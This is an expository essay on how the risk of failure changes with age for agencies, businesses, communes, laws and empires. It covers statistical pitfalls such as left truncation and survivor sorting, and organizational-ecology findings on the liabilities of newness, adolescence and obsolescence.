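An analyst who counts all 720 agencies from their founding dates will find that none closed in their first two years, because an agency had to survive those years to get onto the register. Risk then seems to rise with age, from zero to 10%. An analyst who counts from registration instead will find a flat 10%. Both miss the dangerous first year, so left truncation handled in these ways hides a real fall in the hazard rate, whereas sorting creates a false one. Left truncation also means we can learn little about the risk just after founding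 from the flat hazard rate that Daepp and colleagues found for companies. Their companies were publicly traded, and many had presumably survived some years of private ownership first.

The remedy is to count an arrangement at a given age only if someone was already observing it when it reached that age. These arrangements form the risk set for that age, and the hazard rate is the share of them that end in the next interval, per unit of time. Suppose we also have full records, from founding onwards, for a second cohort of 1,000 agencies with the same risks. If we count the 720 late entrants from founding, the first-year risk is 200 closures among 1,720 agencies, or 11.6%. With risk sets, it is 200 among 1,000, or 20%. The late entrants join the risk set in the third year, when 144 of 1,440 agencies close, or 10%.

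Risk sets can't recover data from the years before observation began. They are also reliable only if agencies join the register for reasons unrelated to their chances of closing soon. If officials add agencies only once those agencies become prominent, the late entrants will be unusually durable, and including them will make risk seem to fall with age.

Lists that contain only survivors are worse, because they make everything old look durable. Suppose that all laws in a country have a 5% chance of repeal every year, at every age. An archive has complete records of 1,000 laws passed ten years ago. It also holds laws passed fifty years ago, but only the 77 out of an original 1,000 that are still in force. An analyst who combines the two groups and counts every law from its passage will find a risk of about 4.5% a year for the first ten years and zero from year eleven to year fifty, because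 the only laws observed at those later ages are the 77 survivors. The laws will seem to become permanent after a decade, even though their true risk never changed.

With risk sets, the 77 old laws count only from age fifty, when they appear on the list and observation begins. We can't use them to estimate the risk between years eleven and fifty, and we can use them for later years only if someone records which of them lawmakers repeal.

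A snapshot of what exists today also exaggerates how long things usually last. If agencies open at a steady pace and face a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the average agency lasts ten years. But the agencies that exist on any given day will last an average of twenty years from opening to closing, because longer-lived agencies are more likely to exist on that day. The old institutions around us are a sample of this kind, so they are a poor guide to how durable new ones are.

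### Telling strengthening from sorting

Sorting remains a problem even when records are complete. If we have only one lifetime for each agency and no other information, hardening and sorting can fit the same falling hazard rate equally well. In 1980 Tony Lancaster and Stephen Nickell argued that the proportional hazard model, the standard one in this field, couldn't separate them at all. Elbers and Ridder showed that it can if we observe a characteristic that affects the hazard rate.

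Suppose that at founding, agencies with a basis in statute have a hazard rate of 10% and those without one have a rate of 20%. In the first case below, every agency's hazard rate falls with age and there are no hidden differences. In the second, no agency's hazard rate falls with age, but frailty varies between agencies (θ = 1).

| Age | Hardening: no statute / statute | Sorting: no statute / statute |
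|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| 10 | 10% / 5% | 6.7% / 5% |
| 20 | 6.7% / 3.3% | 4% / 3.3% |

The agencies with a statute have the same hazard rate under hardening and sorting, so their records alone can't distinguish the two. Under hardening, agencies without a statute remain twice as risky. Under sorting, the gap closes because the group without a statute loses its fragile agencies faster. Vaupel and Yashin also treat this kind of convergence as a clue to hidden differences.

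The method depends on the strong assumption that having a statute changes the risk by the same factor at every age. If a statute matters less as an agency gets older, the gap will close even without sorting. The hidden differences must also be unrelated to whether an agency has a statute. *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives other conditions under which the two causes can be separated. Some of these need no observed characteristics, but they assume a particular family of formulas for the hazard rate.

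Sorting can mislead even someone running a randomized experiment. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, a treatment lowers the risk of frail people at all ages and does nothing for robust ones. As frail people die, both the treated and untreated groups come to consist mostly of robust people, and the treatment seems to lose its effect. An experimenter who assigned legal protections to new agencies at random could likewise wrongly conclude that the protections stop working as agencies age.

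*On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, by Ridder and Verbakel, finds that an analyst who leaves out relevant characteristics will estimate a hazard rate that rises less with age, or falls more, than the true one. The analyst will also underestimate the effects of the characteristics that are included. A hazard rate that still rises in such an analysis is therefore fairly good evidence that arrangements become less durable with age, while a falling one is weaker evidence that they become more durable.

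One way to reduce the error is to compare arrangements that started out alike, such as laws that passed by similar margins or agencies with similar budgets. If we had known which of the 1,000 agencies in the opening example were fragile, we could have separated them from the rest and seen a flat hazard rate in each half. The comparison has to use conditions at the founding, because an agency's later budget may be a result of its survival. But it's hard to measure everything that matters. In Austrian employment records, Alvarez and colleagues found that splitting workers by sex explained almost none of the sorting among people out of work. Splitting them by how likely their old employer was to take them back explained some of it, but most came from differences that weren't in the data.

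Repeated spells are more informative than single ones. A spell is one complete period in a state, such as the time between losing a job and finding another. Alvarez and colleagues illustrate the value of repeated spells with two imaginary economies. In one, all workers are identical and spells differ in length only by chance. In the other, each worker always takes the same time to find a job, but that time varies between workers. The two economies can produce the same distribution of first spells. A second spell for each worker makes them easy to tell apart, because the lengths of a worker's two spells are uncorrelated in the first economy and perfectly correlated in the second.

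The Austrian data cover 1986 to 2007 and include 783,810 workers whose first two spells out of work each ended within 104 weeks. The correlation between the two spells was 0.24, so the answer lies between the two extremes. The researchers then separated the causes using a model of when people take jobs. The table gives the chance of finding a job in a given week.

| Time out of work | Whole group | With sorting removed |
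|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 4.5–5.0% (about week 10) | 7.0–7.7% (about week 19) |
| One year | 0.8–1.0% | 3.9–4.6% |
| Two years | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–1.7% |

The group's rate fell more than twentyfold between its peak and the two-year mark. With sorting removed, it fell four- to sixfold. Long spells out of work did make it harder to find a job, but most of the apparent effect came from sorting. Some earlier studies found that observed differences between workers explained little of the decline and concluded that hidden differences probably didn't matter much either. The Austrian results are evidence against that inference.

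Research on shop prices reached a similar result by a different method. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2025), in *Consistent Evidence on Duration Dependence of Price Changes*, developed an estimator for the proportional hazard model that makes no assumption about how hidden differences are distributed. The 2021 version of the paper applied it to weekly store data and found that such differences explain much of the fall in the hazard rate of price changes. The rest of the fall was real, in that a price that had stood for longer was less likely to change in the following week even after accounting for sorting.

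Studying repeated spells introduces another selection problem. The Austrian method relies on people who lost a job, found another and then lost that one too, so it gives less weight to those who found lasting work. Researchers also can't tell from completed spells alone how many spells would never end. When the researchers assumed that every worker would eventually return to work, their model predicted that 99% of first spells would end within 104 weeks, but the true figure was between 76% and 89%. They had to use unfinished spells to estimate that about a third of workers had some chance of never working again.

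The method carries over only partly to institutions. A country that has replaced its constitution several times provides several spells, but each one may affect the next. A country may have had three coups because it was fragile all along, or because the first coup made the others more likely. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* warns that the record of a single system can't separate these explanations, however many events it contains. Comparing many countries helps only if we can assume something about how one coup affects the next.

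We have even less to go on when an arrangement has begun once and never ended. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. It may have been very sturdy from the start, it may have grown sturdier as Americans built their laws and careers around it, or it may have survived by luck. Its record fits all three explanations. Ord notes that we could tell a population of unchanging objects from one whose members grow stronger if we could inspect each object closely or run repeated experiments on it. We can't rerun American history, but we can look for direct signs of strengthening, such as whether similar attempts to overturn an institution gain less support as it gets older.

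## Why young organizations fail more often

Organizations are useful for studying whether arrangements grow more durable with age, because there are records of thousands of them opening and closing, and sociologists have proposed specific reasons why they should become more durable. In a 1965 chapter on social structure, Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations are more likely to fail than old ones. He called this the liability of newness and gave four main explanations for it.

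### What a new organization lacks

People in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody there has held before. A new head of purchasing at an old hospital can ask the last one how things work, but the staff of a new hospital have to work it out among themselves. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) points out that this takes time and effort that established competitors don't have to spend.

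Many people in a young organization are strangers to one another. They don't yet know who keeps promises, so they have to check each other's work or take risks on people they can't judge.

A third difficulty is that most customers and suppliers already deal with someone else. Singh and Lumsden say that one of the key reasons new organizations fail is that they do not win business from established competitors.

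Finally, a new organization has to find money and staff quickly, often without a record to show lenders. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, stresses how unequally equipped founders are to do this. Some bring family wealth or property, while others bring almost nothing.

The first three explanations describe true duration dependence. A hospital's own risk of closing falls as its staff learn their jobs, come to trust each other and build up regular patients. Scarce resources can produce either duration dependence or sorting. An organization may lower its own risk over time by saving money and earning a credit rating, but poorly funded organizations also tend to fail first, which leaves a better-funded group of survivors.

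Ruef argues that the hazard rate also falls because founding is a series of risky steps. Writing a business plan may show the founders that their idea won't make money. Applying for a permit or a patent may end in refusal and the loss of backers. Once an organization gets through these steps, it doesn't face them again. On this account, the liability of newness should be small for organizations that need little setting up, such as trade associations run from a member's office, and large for technology start-ups that depend on a few big funding rounds and product launches.

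Stinchcombe was especially concerned with new forms of organization, as Talking About Organizations' *104* explains in its summary of his chapter. The distinction matters because an organization can be new while its form is old. The founders of a country's thousandth credit union can copy the other 999 and hire people who have worked in them. The founders of the first had to invent the roles and persuade the public that such a thing could be trusted. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, measured both ages. It found strong evidence that communes matured, which lowered their risk of ending, and that communes built on longer-established designs were safer because those designs had gained legitimacy. (It also found that communes deteriorated with age, so maturing was only part of the story.)

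### Reliable organizations and selection

In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered a different explanation, arguing that modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. A bank's customers want the same service every week, and its regulators want to know how it reached its decisions. To meet these demands, an organization has to keep reproducing the same offices, procedures and lines of authority. Organizations get better at this as they age, because their members learn how to do it and outsiders come to accept them. They also become more inert, since a structure that reproduces itself easily is hard to change.

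This argument involves both sorting and strengthening, since selection favours reliable organizations and each organization is also supposed to become more reliable with age. The common summary, "selection favours reliability", mentions only the sorting. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) proves a formal version of the sorting part. Under its assumptions, selection raises median inertia over time in a population that no new organizations enter. The fact that old organizations are rigid and reliable is therefore not enough to show that age made them so.

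### Unions, chip makers and newspapers

In 1983, Freeman, Carroll and Hannan tested the liability of newness on American national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. They modelled how death rates varied with age and found that young organizations were at greater risk in all three populations.

They also separated organizations that dissolved from those absorbed in mergers, and found that age affected the two risks differently. Stinchcombe's explanations are mostly about dissolution. A union whose members don't trust each other may fall apart, but it can merge only if another organization considers it worth absorbing. The total hazard rate is the sum of the two rates, so pooling them can hide the effect of age. Suppose the risk of dissolution falls from 10% a year to 4% as organizations age, while the risk of merger rises from 2% to 8%. The total stays at 12%,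 and an analyst who counts every disappearance as a death will conclude that age makes no difference.

Size could also explain why young organizations fail more often. They are usually small, and small organizations have less to fall back on in a bad year. Freeman and his colleagues found that small and large organizations each faced their own extra risks, but the effect of age remained after they controlled for size.

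Hidden differences between organizations are harder to control for than size, and in 1990 Singh and Lumsden still thought they might explain the whole pattern. They report that Hannan had fitted models that allow for such differences and still found that risk fell with age. This is evidence that organizations do grow somewhat more durable as they age, although such models depend on assumptions about what the hidden differences look like.

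### From the first idea

Most early studies took their data from registers and directories, which list an organization only once it is operating. Singh and Lumsden note that researchers usually didn't count an attempt to organize as a founding. Yet the difficulties Stinchcombe described are worst during the attempt.

*"The liability of newness" revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) analyzes 1,030 ventures from a survey of people who were trying to start a business. Interviewers screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find them, then contacted them again every year until 2011. A venture's age is counted from the month its founders began working on it, and the venture ends when they give up and nobody else carries on. About half of the ventures ended during the study.

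Yang and Aldrich found that the hazard rate for ventures was 3.1% a month at the start and fell steadily to about 1.5% by the fortieth month. Over a full year, those rates would end about 31% and 17% of ventures. The starting figure is uncertain, because Yang and Aldrich elsewhere put the highest rate at 2.6%. Even that is well above the peak of 1.8% that Brüderl and Schüssler found in 1990 among businesses registered in Munich. In the Munich data, risk was low at first and rose before it fell, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. Yang and Aldrich found no such early rise.

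Even this survey missed founders who gave up before the interviewers called. Yang and Aldrich used risk sets to deal with this left truncation.

They then tested what lowered the risk. The table shows the reduction in a venture's hazard rate associated with each step, first in a model with only steps of the same kind and then in a model with all the steps. Both models control for whether the venture was making money.

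| Step taken by the founders | Steps of the same kind only | All steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Signed an agreement on ownership shares | 46% | 44% |
| Joined a trade association | 38% | 31% |
| Retained an accountant | 32% | 28% |
| Retained a lawyer | 30% | 25% |
| Registered with a government agency | 27% | 15% (not significant) |
| Began a business plan | 26% | 23% |
| Invested another $1,000 after the first year | 25% | 25% |

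Founders' prior experience and first-year funding mattered much less. Ten years' experience in the same industry cut the hazard rate by about 20%, but having been a manager or having started other businesses made no significant difference. Money invested in the first year seemed to help, but the effect disappeared once the model included later investment. Ventures that were earning more than they spent had a hazard rate 65% lower than those with no revenue, but revenue without a surplus made no significant difference.

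These results support Stinchcombe's ideas about roles and resources better than his idea about strangers. If distrust among strangers is a major cause of early failure, founders who already know each other should have an advantage, but Yang and Aldrich found no significant benefit from having worked together before or from belonging to the same household. The large effect of ownership agreements may mean that written contracts prevent disputes better than familiarity does, though more than half of the ventures had only one owner and so needed neither.

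Yang and Aldrich counted a venture as having a business plan in every month after its founders began one, so their estimate averages any early danger from planning with later benefits. Their result therefore may not contradict Ruef, who expected planning to be a dangerous moment.

The steps in the table may partly be signs that a venture was already likely to last, rather than causes of its durability. Founders who can see that a venture is going well have more reason to pay a lawyer, and controlling for revenue doesn't capture everything they know, such as a promising conversation with a buyer. Determined founders may also take more of these steps and refuse to give up. Ventures with a full-time owner had a 25% lower hazard rate, but the difference was no longer significant once the model included the steps themselves. Yang and Aldrich conclude that commitment lowers the risk of failure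 by leading founders to take the steps. The same result would appear if the steps were mainly a sign of commitment, in which case risk falls with age partly because less determined founders quit earlier.

Multiplying the estimates in the right-hand column gives a venture with a plan, an accountant, a lawyer and a trade association membership about 29% of the hazard rate of a venture of the same age with none of them. These steps probably explain part of the halving of risk. They could more than explain it if their effects are causal and most ventures had taken all four by the fortieth month, but only 27% of ventures ever retained a lawyer and 23% joined a trade association.

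In official statistics, the hazard keeps falling for longer. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly a fifth of new private business establishments close within a year, about half within five years and about 65% within ten. The annual hazard is therefore about 20% in the first year, 11% over the next four and 7% over the five after that. The Bureau counts an establishment, meaning a single workplace, only once it has employees, so these statistics also leave out the stage that Yang and Aldrich studied.

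### Why listed companies look different

Daepp and colleagues found that listed North American companies die at a nearly constant rate, which seems to contradict the claim that young organizations fail more often. The result held across business sectors. It also held separately for mergers and for other deaths, so opposite trends in the two can't have cancelled out to produce it. Estimates of the half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years depending on the method. The lowest estimate used only companies that both appeared and disappeared within the study period, which leaves out the long-lived ones, so a half-life of 10 to 12 years is more believable.

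But Daepp and colleagues measured a company's age from its first sales report in Compustat, a database of public companies, rather than from its founding. A software firm that lists after five years and a brewery that lists after eighty both start at age zero. They therefore found that risk doesn't depend much on time since listing. Their data leave out the private years, when the difficulties Stinchcombe described would have been greatest.

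Listing also brings in new capital, which may protect a company for several years whatever its other weaknesses. Daepp and colleagues mention both this capital and the selection of successful firms as possible reasons why fewer companies died in the first few years than a constant hazard rate would predict. If a company was still fragile when it listed, the money could have kept it alive until it improved, and the records would then show neither the fragility nor the improvement.

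We could check this by finding each company's founding date, building risk sets by true age, and comparing ten-year-old listed companies with fifty-year-old ones. To learn about the private years, we would need records like Yang and Aldrich's that follow companies for decades.

Stock listing probably can't explain everything, though. Daepp and colleagues cite the economist Alex Coad, who argued that the various liabilities of age are small departures from a lifespan distribution that is otherwise close to exponential. They also cite a later study that found the same in Italian, Spanish and French firms. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism*, a British study of listed companies, found that about half survived each ten-year stretch for most of the period from 1948 to 2018, and that 19 of 1,513 lasted all seventy years. If exactly half had survived each decade, about 12 would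 have been left. The difference is too small to suggest that the survivors had become much safer.

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if most of the strengthening happens early. An organization's risk falls quickly while its founders are still arranging money, roles and customers, then more slowly over the next several years. After that, an extra decade seems to add little protection, and none of the studies gives much reason to expect a company listed for forty years to be safer than one listed for twenty. We can't combine the studies into a single curve, because a typical venture in Yang and Aldrich's sample had one or two owners and would never have issued shares.

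Much older companies are harder to explain with a constant hazard rate. Daepp and colleagues calculated that at a rate of about 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, and the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. The calculation is very sensitive to the rate. At the same researchers' estimate of 5.8% a year, about 300,000 companies would reach 100 and about 900 would reach 200. A constant rate is therefore compatible with a few centuries-old firms, but not with one that lasts 1,400 years. Either that firm's risk fell greatly at some point, or it belonged from the start to a small group of unusually safe businesses.

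## Delayed failure, obsolescence and decline in old organizations

An organization's risk of failure can rise after its founding and then fall, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. The risk starts low because even a weak organization can survive for a while on its initial resources. A restaurant that opens with enough cash to cover eighteen months of losses can stay open for most of that time with few customers. The owner closes it when the money runs out, or sooner if she loses patience. In a large group of such restaurants, few close in the first months and many close as the savings run out. Closures then become rarer because most of the remaining restaurants have found customers.

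Fichman and Levinthal (1991), in *Honeymoons and the Liability of Adolescence*, argue that many social and business relationships begin with a stock of assets, such as money, trust, goodwill, psychological commitment or a favourable first impression. This stock keeps the relationship going when early results are bad, and a larger stock makes this honeymoon period longer. Losses use up money directly, but beliefs weaken as evidence builds up, so a founder who is sure of her idea can attribute one bad quarter to luck but not three bad years.

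Honeymoon periods, when the risk of ending is initially low, also occur where nobody is living off savings. In *Dynamics of Interorganizational Attachments*, Levinthal and Fichman (1988) studied how long companies kept the same auditor and found that the risk of a split rose early in the relationship.

The age at which risk peaks varies widely, as we would expect if it depends on the founding stock. Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, found the pattern in Munich business records, and Yang and Aldrich say the rise in risk in this and similar studies lasts only through the early months. For American brewpubs, the peak comes at about four years, according to an estimate discussed below. Internet start-ups probably fall in between, since Ruef cites statistics from 2000 suggesting that over half would run out of capital within two years.

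Researchers may have missed the pattern at first because of the models they fitted. Fichman and Levinthal point out that many standard models, such as the Weibull, allow the hazard rate to move in only one direction. In *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, Mahmood used a log-logistic model, in which the hazard rate can rise and then fall, and found that it fit new establishments fairly well in every industry examined. But the hazard rate in this model can't rise again after falling, so the model would miss any late rise in failure among old organizations.

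A peak in the hazard rate can have causes other than a founding stock running out. Ruef notes that most studies never measured the stock. He suggests that the peak could instead come from the risky steps of founding, which new ventures often take months or years to complete. To separate the two explanations, we could check whether the peak comes later for better-funded ventures or follows the risky steps. Chance alone can also produce a peak, as in the random-walk account of the Lindy effect.

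### Obsolescence and senescence

Organizations may also become more likely to fail as they age, for two reasons. The first is obsolescence. An organization tends to keep the strategy and structure of its early years, which sociologists call imprinting, and these suit its customers or members less well as conditions change. The second is senescence, an internal decline in which rules accumulate, past investments limit managers' choices, and a small group of leaders holds on to power.

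Ruef explains that obsolescence and senescence could in principle be told apart if an organization's surroundings did not change. Senescence would still raise the organization's risk of failure, but obsolescence would not, because it would fit its surroundings as well as ever. In practice, researchers seldom know how fast the surroundings are changing, so they have trouble telling which process they are observing.

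Daepp and colleagues summarize an argument by Sørensen and Stuart that firms become more competent with age by specializing. On this view, specialized experience lowers a firm's risk of failure in ordinary years but leaves it more exposed to new kinds of shocks.

*A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (Barron, West and Hannan, 1994), a main source for the idea of senescence, found that the risk of failure rose with age among New York City credit unions from 1914 to 1990. Many other studies find that older organizations are safer, but much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers treat size. According to *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, 2015), risk among old organizations tends to fall with age in analyses that ignore changes in size and to rise in analyses that control for size.

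Size may work as a rough control for sorting. Small organizations fail early, so the average survivor grows larger and has more reserves, even if every organization is slowly declining. Comparing old and young organizations of the same size removes much of that advantage and makes the decline visible.

The nearly constant hazard rate of listed companies, discussed in the previous section, may hide a similar decline. Sorting lowers a group's hazard rate at a speed equal to the variance in its members' rates, so if companies differ in risk and the group's rate stays flat, their own risks must be rising on average. Suppose the average rate is 5.8% a year and the standard deviation among surviving companies is three percentage points. The variance is then 0.0009, so the average company's own risk must rise by about 0.09 percentage points a year, or one point every eleven years. Nobody has measured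 that standard deviation, and the group's rate is only approximately flat, so the calculation suggests that companies may decline with age but doesn't establish it.

Some data show organizations becoming more durable at first and less durable later. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012) covers West German workplaces from 1975 to 2006. Workplaces up to five years old were much more likely to close than older ones. The exit rate fell with age at first and then rose.

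### Which assumptions produce which curve

By the late 1990s, sociologists had evidence for hazard rates that fell with age, rose with age, or rose and then fell. Hannan (1998), in *Rethinking Age Dependence in Organizational Mortality*, used formal logic to work out the assumptions behind each claim. His arguments use five concepts: endowment (the founding stock), imprinting, inertia (difficulty in changing), capability (how well the organization does its work) and position (its standing with those it depends on). The table gives the main arguments in plain words.

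| What happens as the organization ages | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Its capability and position improve | Falls |
| The same, but a founding endowment protects it at first | Low, then higher, then falls |
| It keeps its original design while its surroundings drift | Rises once the mismatch is large |
| Its capability declines | Rises even in unchanging surroundings |

The four arguments are compatible. One organization could live off its endowment at two years old, improve at ten and be out of date at forty. Evidence that the risk of failure rises among old credit unions therefore doesn't refute evidence that it falls among new businesses.

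Hannan's approach and others like it had to assume that an organization's life divides into distinct periods and that obsolescence sets in at the same age for every organization in a population. Le Mens and colleagues wanted to derive the periods from their model instead.

### A model of capital, learning and drifting tastes

In their model, first published in 2011, an organization survives on its capital, which includes money, equipment and goodwill. In each period,

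new capital = old capital + trend + luck,

where luck is a random amount that averages zero. The organization fails when its capital reaches zero.

The trend depends on how the organization compares with its rivals. Its fitness is its share of the total appeal of all offers, A/(A + C), where A is the appeal of its own offer to its audience (customers, members or funders) and C is the combined appeal of all rival offers. The organization gains capital on average if this share is large enough to cover its fixed costs, and loses capital if not.

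The 2011 version assumed that organizations keep getting better at serving their audience, which gives three possible curves for risk by age. If an organization starts above the cost threshold, its risk falls with age. If it starts below the threshold but learns enough to pass it, its risk rises and then falls. If it never reaches the threshold, its risk keeps rising.

The 2015 version adds obsolescence. The audience's tastes move steadily away from where they were, and an organization can change its offer to follow them, but the top speed at which it can do so falls towards zero as it ages. Obsolescence sets in at the age when this top speed permanently drops below the speed of tastes. Suppose tastes move one unit a year in a straight line, while an organization can move at most two units a year when new, and this limit halves every decade. The organization can keep up until age ten. Even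 if its offer fits perfectly then, it will be almost three units behind by age twenty and about nine by age thirty.

Learning can't make up for this. In the model, the quality of service determines the fraction of an offer's underlying appeal that the audience feels, and that fraction can't exceed one. A superbly run shop may still fail because few people want what it sells. The damage can take time to appear, though, since an organization that is still learning quickly may keep gaining capital for a while after it begins to fall behind.

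To illustrate the whole curve with a simplified example, suppose 1,000 restaurants open with three units of capital each, and each restaurant gains one unit, loses one or breaks even every year. In the first four years, the chance of a loss is 50% and the chance of a gain is 20%. In years five to eight, the owners have learned the business, so the chance of a loss is 20% and the chance of a gain is 50%. From year nine on, tastes have changed and the original chances return.

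| Year | Period | Share of surviving restaurants that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Learning | 0% |
| 3 | Learning | 12.5% |
| 4 | Learning | 12.9% |
| 5 | Profitable | 5.5% |
| 6 | Profitable | 3.0% |
| 8 | Profitable | 1.6% |
| 9 | Outdated | 3.0% |
| 10 | Outdated | 4.6% |
| 12 | Outdated | 6.6% |
| 14 | Outdated | 7.7% |

No restaurant fails in the first two years, because it takes three losses to use up the founding stock. The odds improve sharply in year five, but the risk of failure keeps falling for another three years as the restaurants rebuild their reserves. Those reserves then delay the effects of obsolescence. The odds in year nine are as bad as in year four, yet the failure rate is less than a quarter of the year-four rate. If the restaurants had been profitable from opening, their yearly risk would have stayed below 1% through year eight.

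If the restaurants had never become profitable, the failure rate would have peaked at 13.8% in year five and then slowly declined. Each would still be losing 0.3 units a year on average, but the unluckiest would already have closed. Someone looking only at the failure rate might think that the survivors were becoming sounder businesses. Le Mens and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Levinthal analysed one population of real organizations in two ways. Risk appeared to fall with age under a standard hazard model, but to rise under a random-walk model, which accounts for this kind of sorting.

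Le Mens and colleagues fitted their own model to 929 American brewpubs and 553 microbreweries. They estimated that a typical brewpub lost capital until it was 3.9 years old, gained capital until 12.6 and then lost it again. Its risk of failure would therefore rise for about four years, fall for almost nine and then rise again. They found no clear sign of obsolescence among microbreweries.

The evidence that brewpubs became obsolete is weaker than these precise ages suggest. Most of the data come from 1980 to 1997, so few brewpubs can have been observed much past age 12.6. The statistical comparison also seems to contain an error. The researchers' manuscript reports that adding obsolescence improves the model's score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, from 1,378.7 to 1,373.4 (lower is better). But the second score matches a penalty for five parameters,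 and the model has six. With the full penalty, which the manuscript applies to the microbreweries, the score is about 1,380, slightly worse than without obsolescence.

Le Mens, Hannan and Polos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, used patent citations to map firms' positions in technology and found that older firms changed position more slowly. However, Ruef raises the possibility that old organizations fail because their leaders attempt major changes that the organizations are too rigid to absorb. If so, a new goal would threaten an old organization more than a new product would.

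How far the model applies to laws and public institutions depends on two of its conditions. The first is that tastes drift. Le Mens and colleagues expect little obsolescence where tastes barely change, as with churches or bakeries in European cities. Some organizations can also delay their own decline by influencing tastes, as record labels do when they promote songs to radio stations. The second condition is that new competitors keep arriving with offers that suit current tastes. A court system or a national regulator usually has no such competitors, so it could fall far behind what people want and still survive.

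### The age of a community and the age of its design

In *Paradise Lost?*, his study of American communes, James Kitts used the difference between a commune's age and the age of its design to separate four processes that researchers had treated as rival explanations.

| | Lowers risk with age | Raises risk with age |
|---|---|---|
| The commune itself | Maturing: strong evidence | Senescence: strong evidence |
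| Its design | Gaining legitimacy: strong evidence | Obsolescence: weaker evidence |

The history of a single commune can't separate the effect of the commune's age from the effect of its design's age, because both increase together. Researchers need communes that adopted the same design at different times, or different designs at the same time. If two ten-year-old communes have designs that are fifteen and sixty years old, the communes' own ages can't explain a difference in risk. Kitts also relied on differences in how the four effects should develop over time.

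The evidence that changing surroundings made obsolescence worse was also weaker. The evidence from communes therefore supports internal decline more strongly than the theory of drifting tastes. Communes may be a special case, since many were founded to limit contact with the outside world.

The distinction between the two ages matters for any institution built from a template, such as a new regulator modelled on one abroad. If regulators behave like communes, the new one will benefit from the template's legitimacy as soon as it opens. It will still have to mature, because its staff need to learn their jobs however old the template is. It will also go through its own senescence, even if the template is long established.

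Replacing an old institution with a new one of the same design remedies senescence but not obsolescence. The new institution starts without the old one's accumulated rules and entrenched leaders, but it also starts without its experience and inherits any mismatch between the design and current conditions. In the terms used for machines, the replacement resets the virtual age of the institution but not that of the design.

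Copies of one template also share its weaknesses. Twenty countries might adopt the same kind of regulator, and all twenty regulators might survive for ten years. Those 200 combined years are little evidence of the design's durability if it fails only under conditions that none of the regulators has faced yet. In that case, one change in conditions could bring down all twenty at about the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

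## Age and collapse in states, empires and constitutions

Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of states, but researchers who estimate hazard rates from those dates disagree about whether states grow more fragile with age. In 2011, Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires, from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, fitted an exponential distribution well, with a mean of about 220 years. This implies a constant hazard rate of about 0.45% a year. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes the result and reprints his data.

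Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They used 324 premodern states from the MOROS (Mortality of States) database, dating from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and 291 from the Seshat database. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern appeared in both databases. It also held when they left out dynasties, which often end early in succession disputes.

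Sorting can't explain the rise, since it only lowers a group's hazard rate. If the records are complete, the states themselves must have become more vulnerable on average. But sorting could explain why the risk levelled off, since states may have kept weakening after 200 years while the frailest collapsed.

### Too few short-lived empires

The two patterns differ most in the early years. Suppose that empires last 220 years on average under both. In the flat pattern, the hazard rate is always 0.45% a year. In the rising pattern, it climbs in a straight line from zero to 0.77% at age 200 and then stays there. The table compares the share of empires that would have ended by each age under each pattern with the share that had ended in Arbesman's data.

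| Ended by age | Flat hazard | Rising hazard | Arbesman's 41 empires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 18% | 44% |
| 200 | 60% | 54% | 63% |
| 400 | 84% | 90% | 90% |

The 41 empires in Arbesman's data don't closely fit either the flat-hazard model or the rising-hazard model. The flat-hazard model predicts that about eight would end within fifty years, but only two did. Another 16 ended in the next fifty years, far more than the rising-hazard model predicts.

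The shortage of very short-lived empires may only mean that historians have forgotten them. Arbesman's data came from surveys by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who covered the best-known empires of each period. An empire that collapsed within a generation was unlikely to become well known, so the data can't show whether young empires rarely collapsed.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, got the same result as Arbesman from a larger sample. An exponential distribution with a mean of 298 years fit the lifespans of 168 empires from the past five thousand years. If their risk of ending had climbed from zero over two centuries, about 11% would have ended by age 100, compared with about 29% under a constant hazard. A sample of 168 should be large enough to detect that difference. The test somewhat overstates the fit because Ciliberti estimated the mean from the same data.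 Even so, researchers probably disagree more because of how they choose and date states than because of how many they include.

### How dates and definitions change the result

*Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) counts a breakdown as the end of an empire, rather than an interruption, if it lasted more than 30% of the empire's previous lifespan. Taagepera admitted that this rough rule was arbitrary. Under it, forty years of chaos would end a hundred-year-old empire but not a five-hundred-year-old one. The rule makes old empires more durable by definition and could hide a real rise in fragility with age.

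Taagepera also had to decide how to classify foreign conquerors who adopted local customs. The Hyksos, who came from Syria, ruled Egypt for about 80 years until 1570 BCE. He counted their rule as a break between the Middle and New Empires, which lasted about 300 and 500 years in Arbesman's data. He noted that the two might have counted as a single empire of record duration if he had treated the Hyksos as assimilated.

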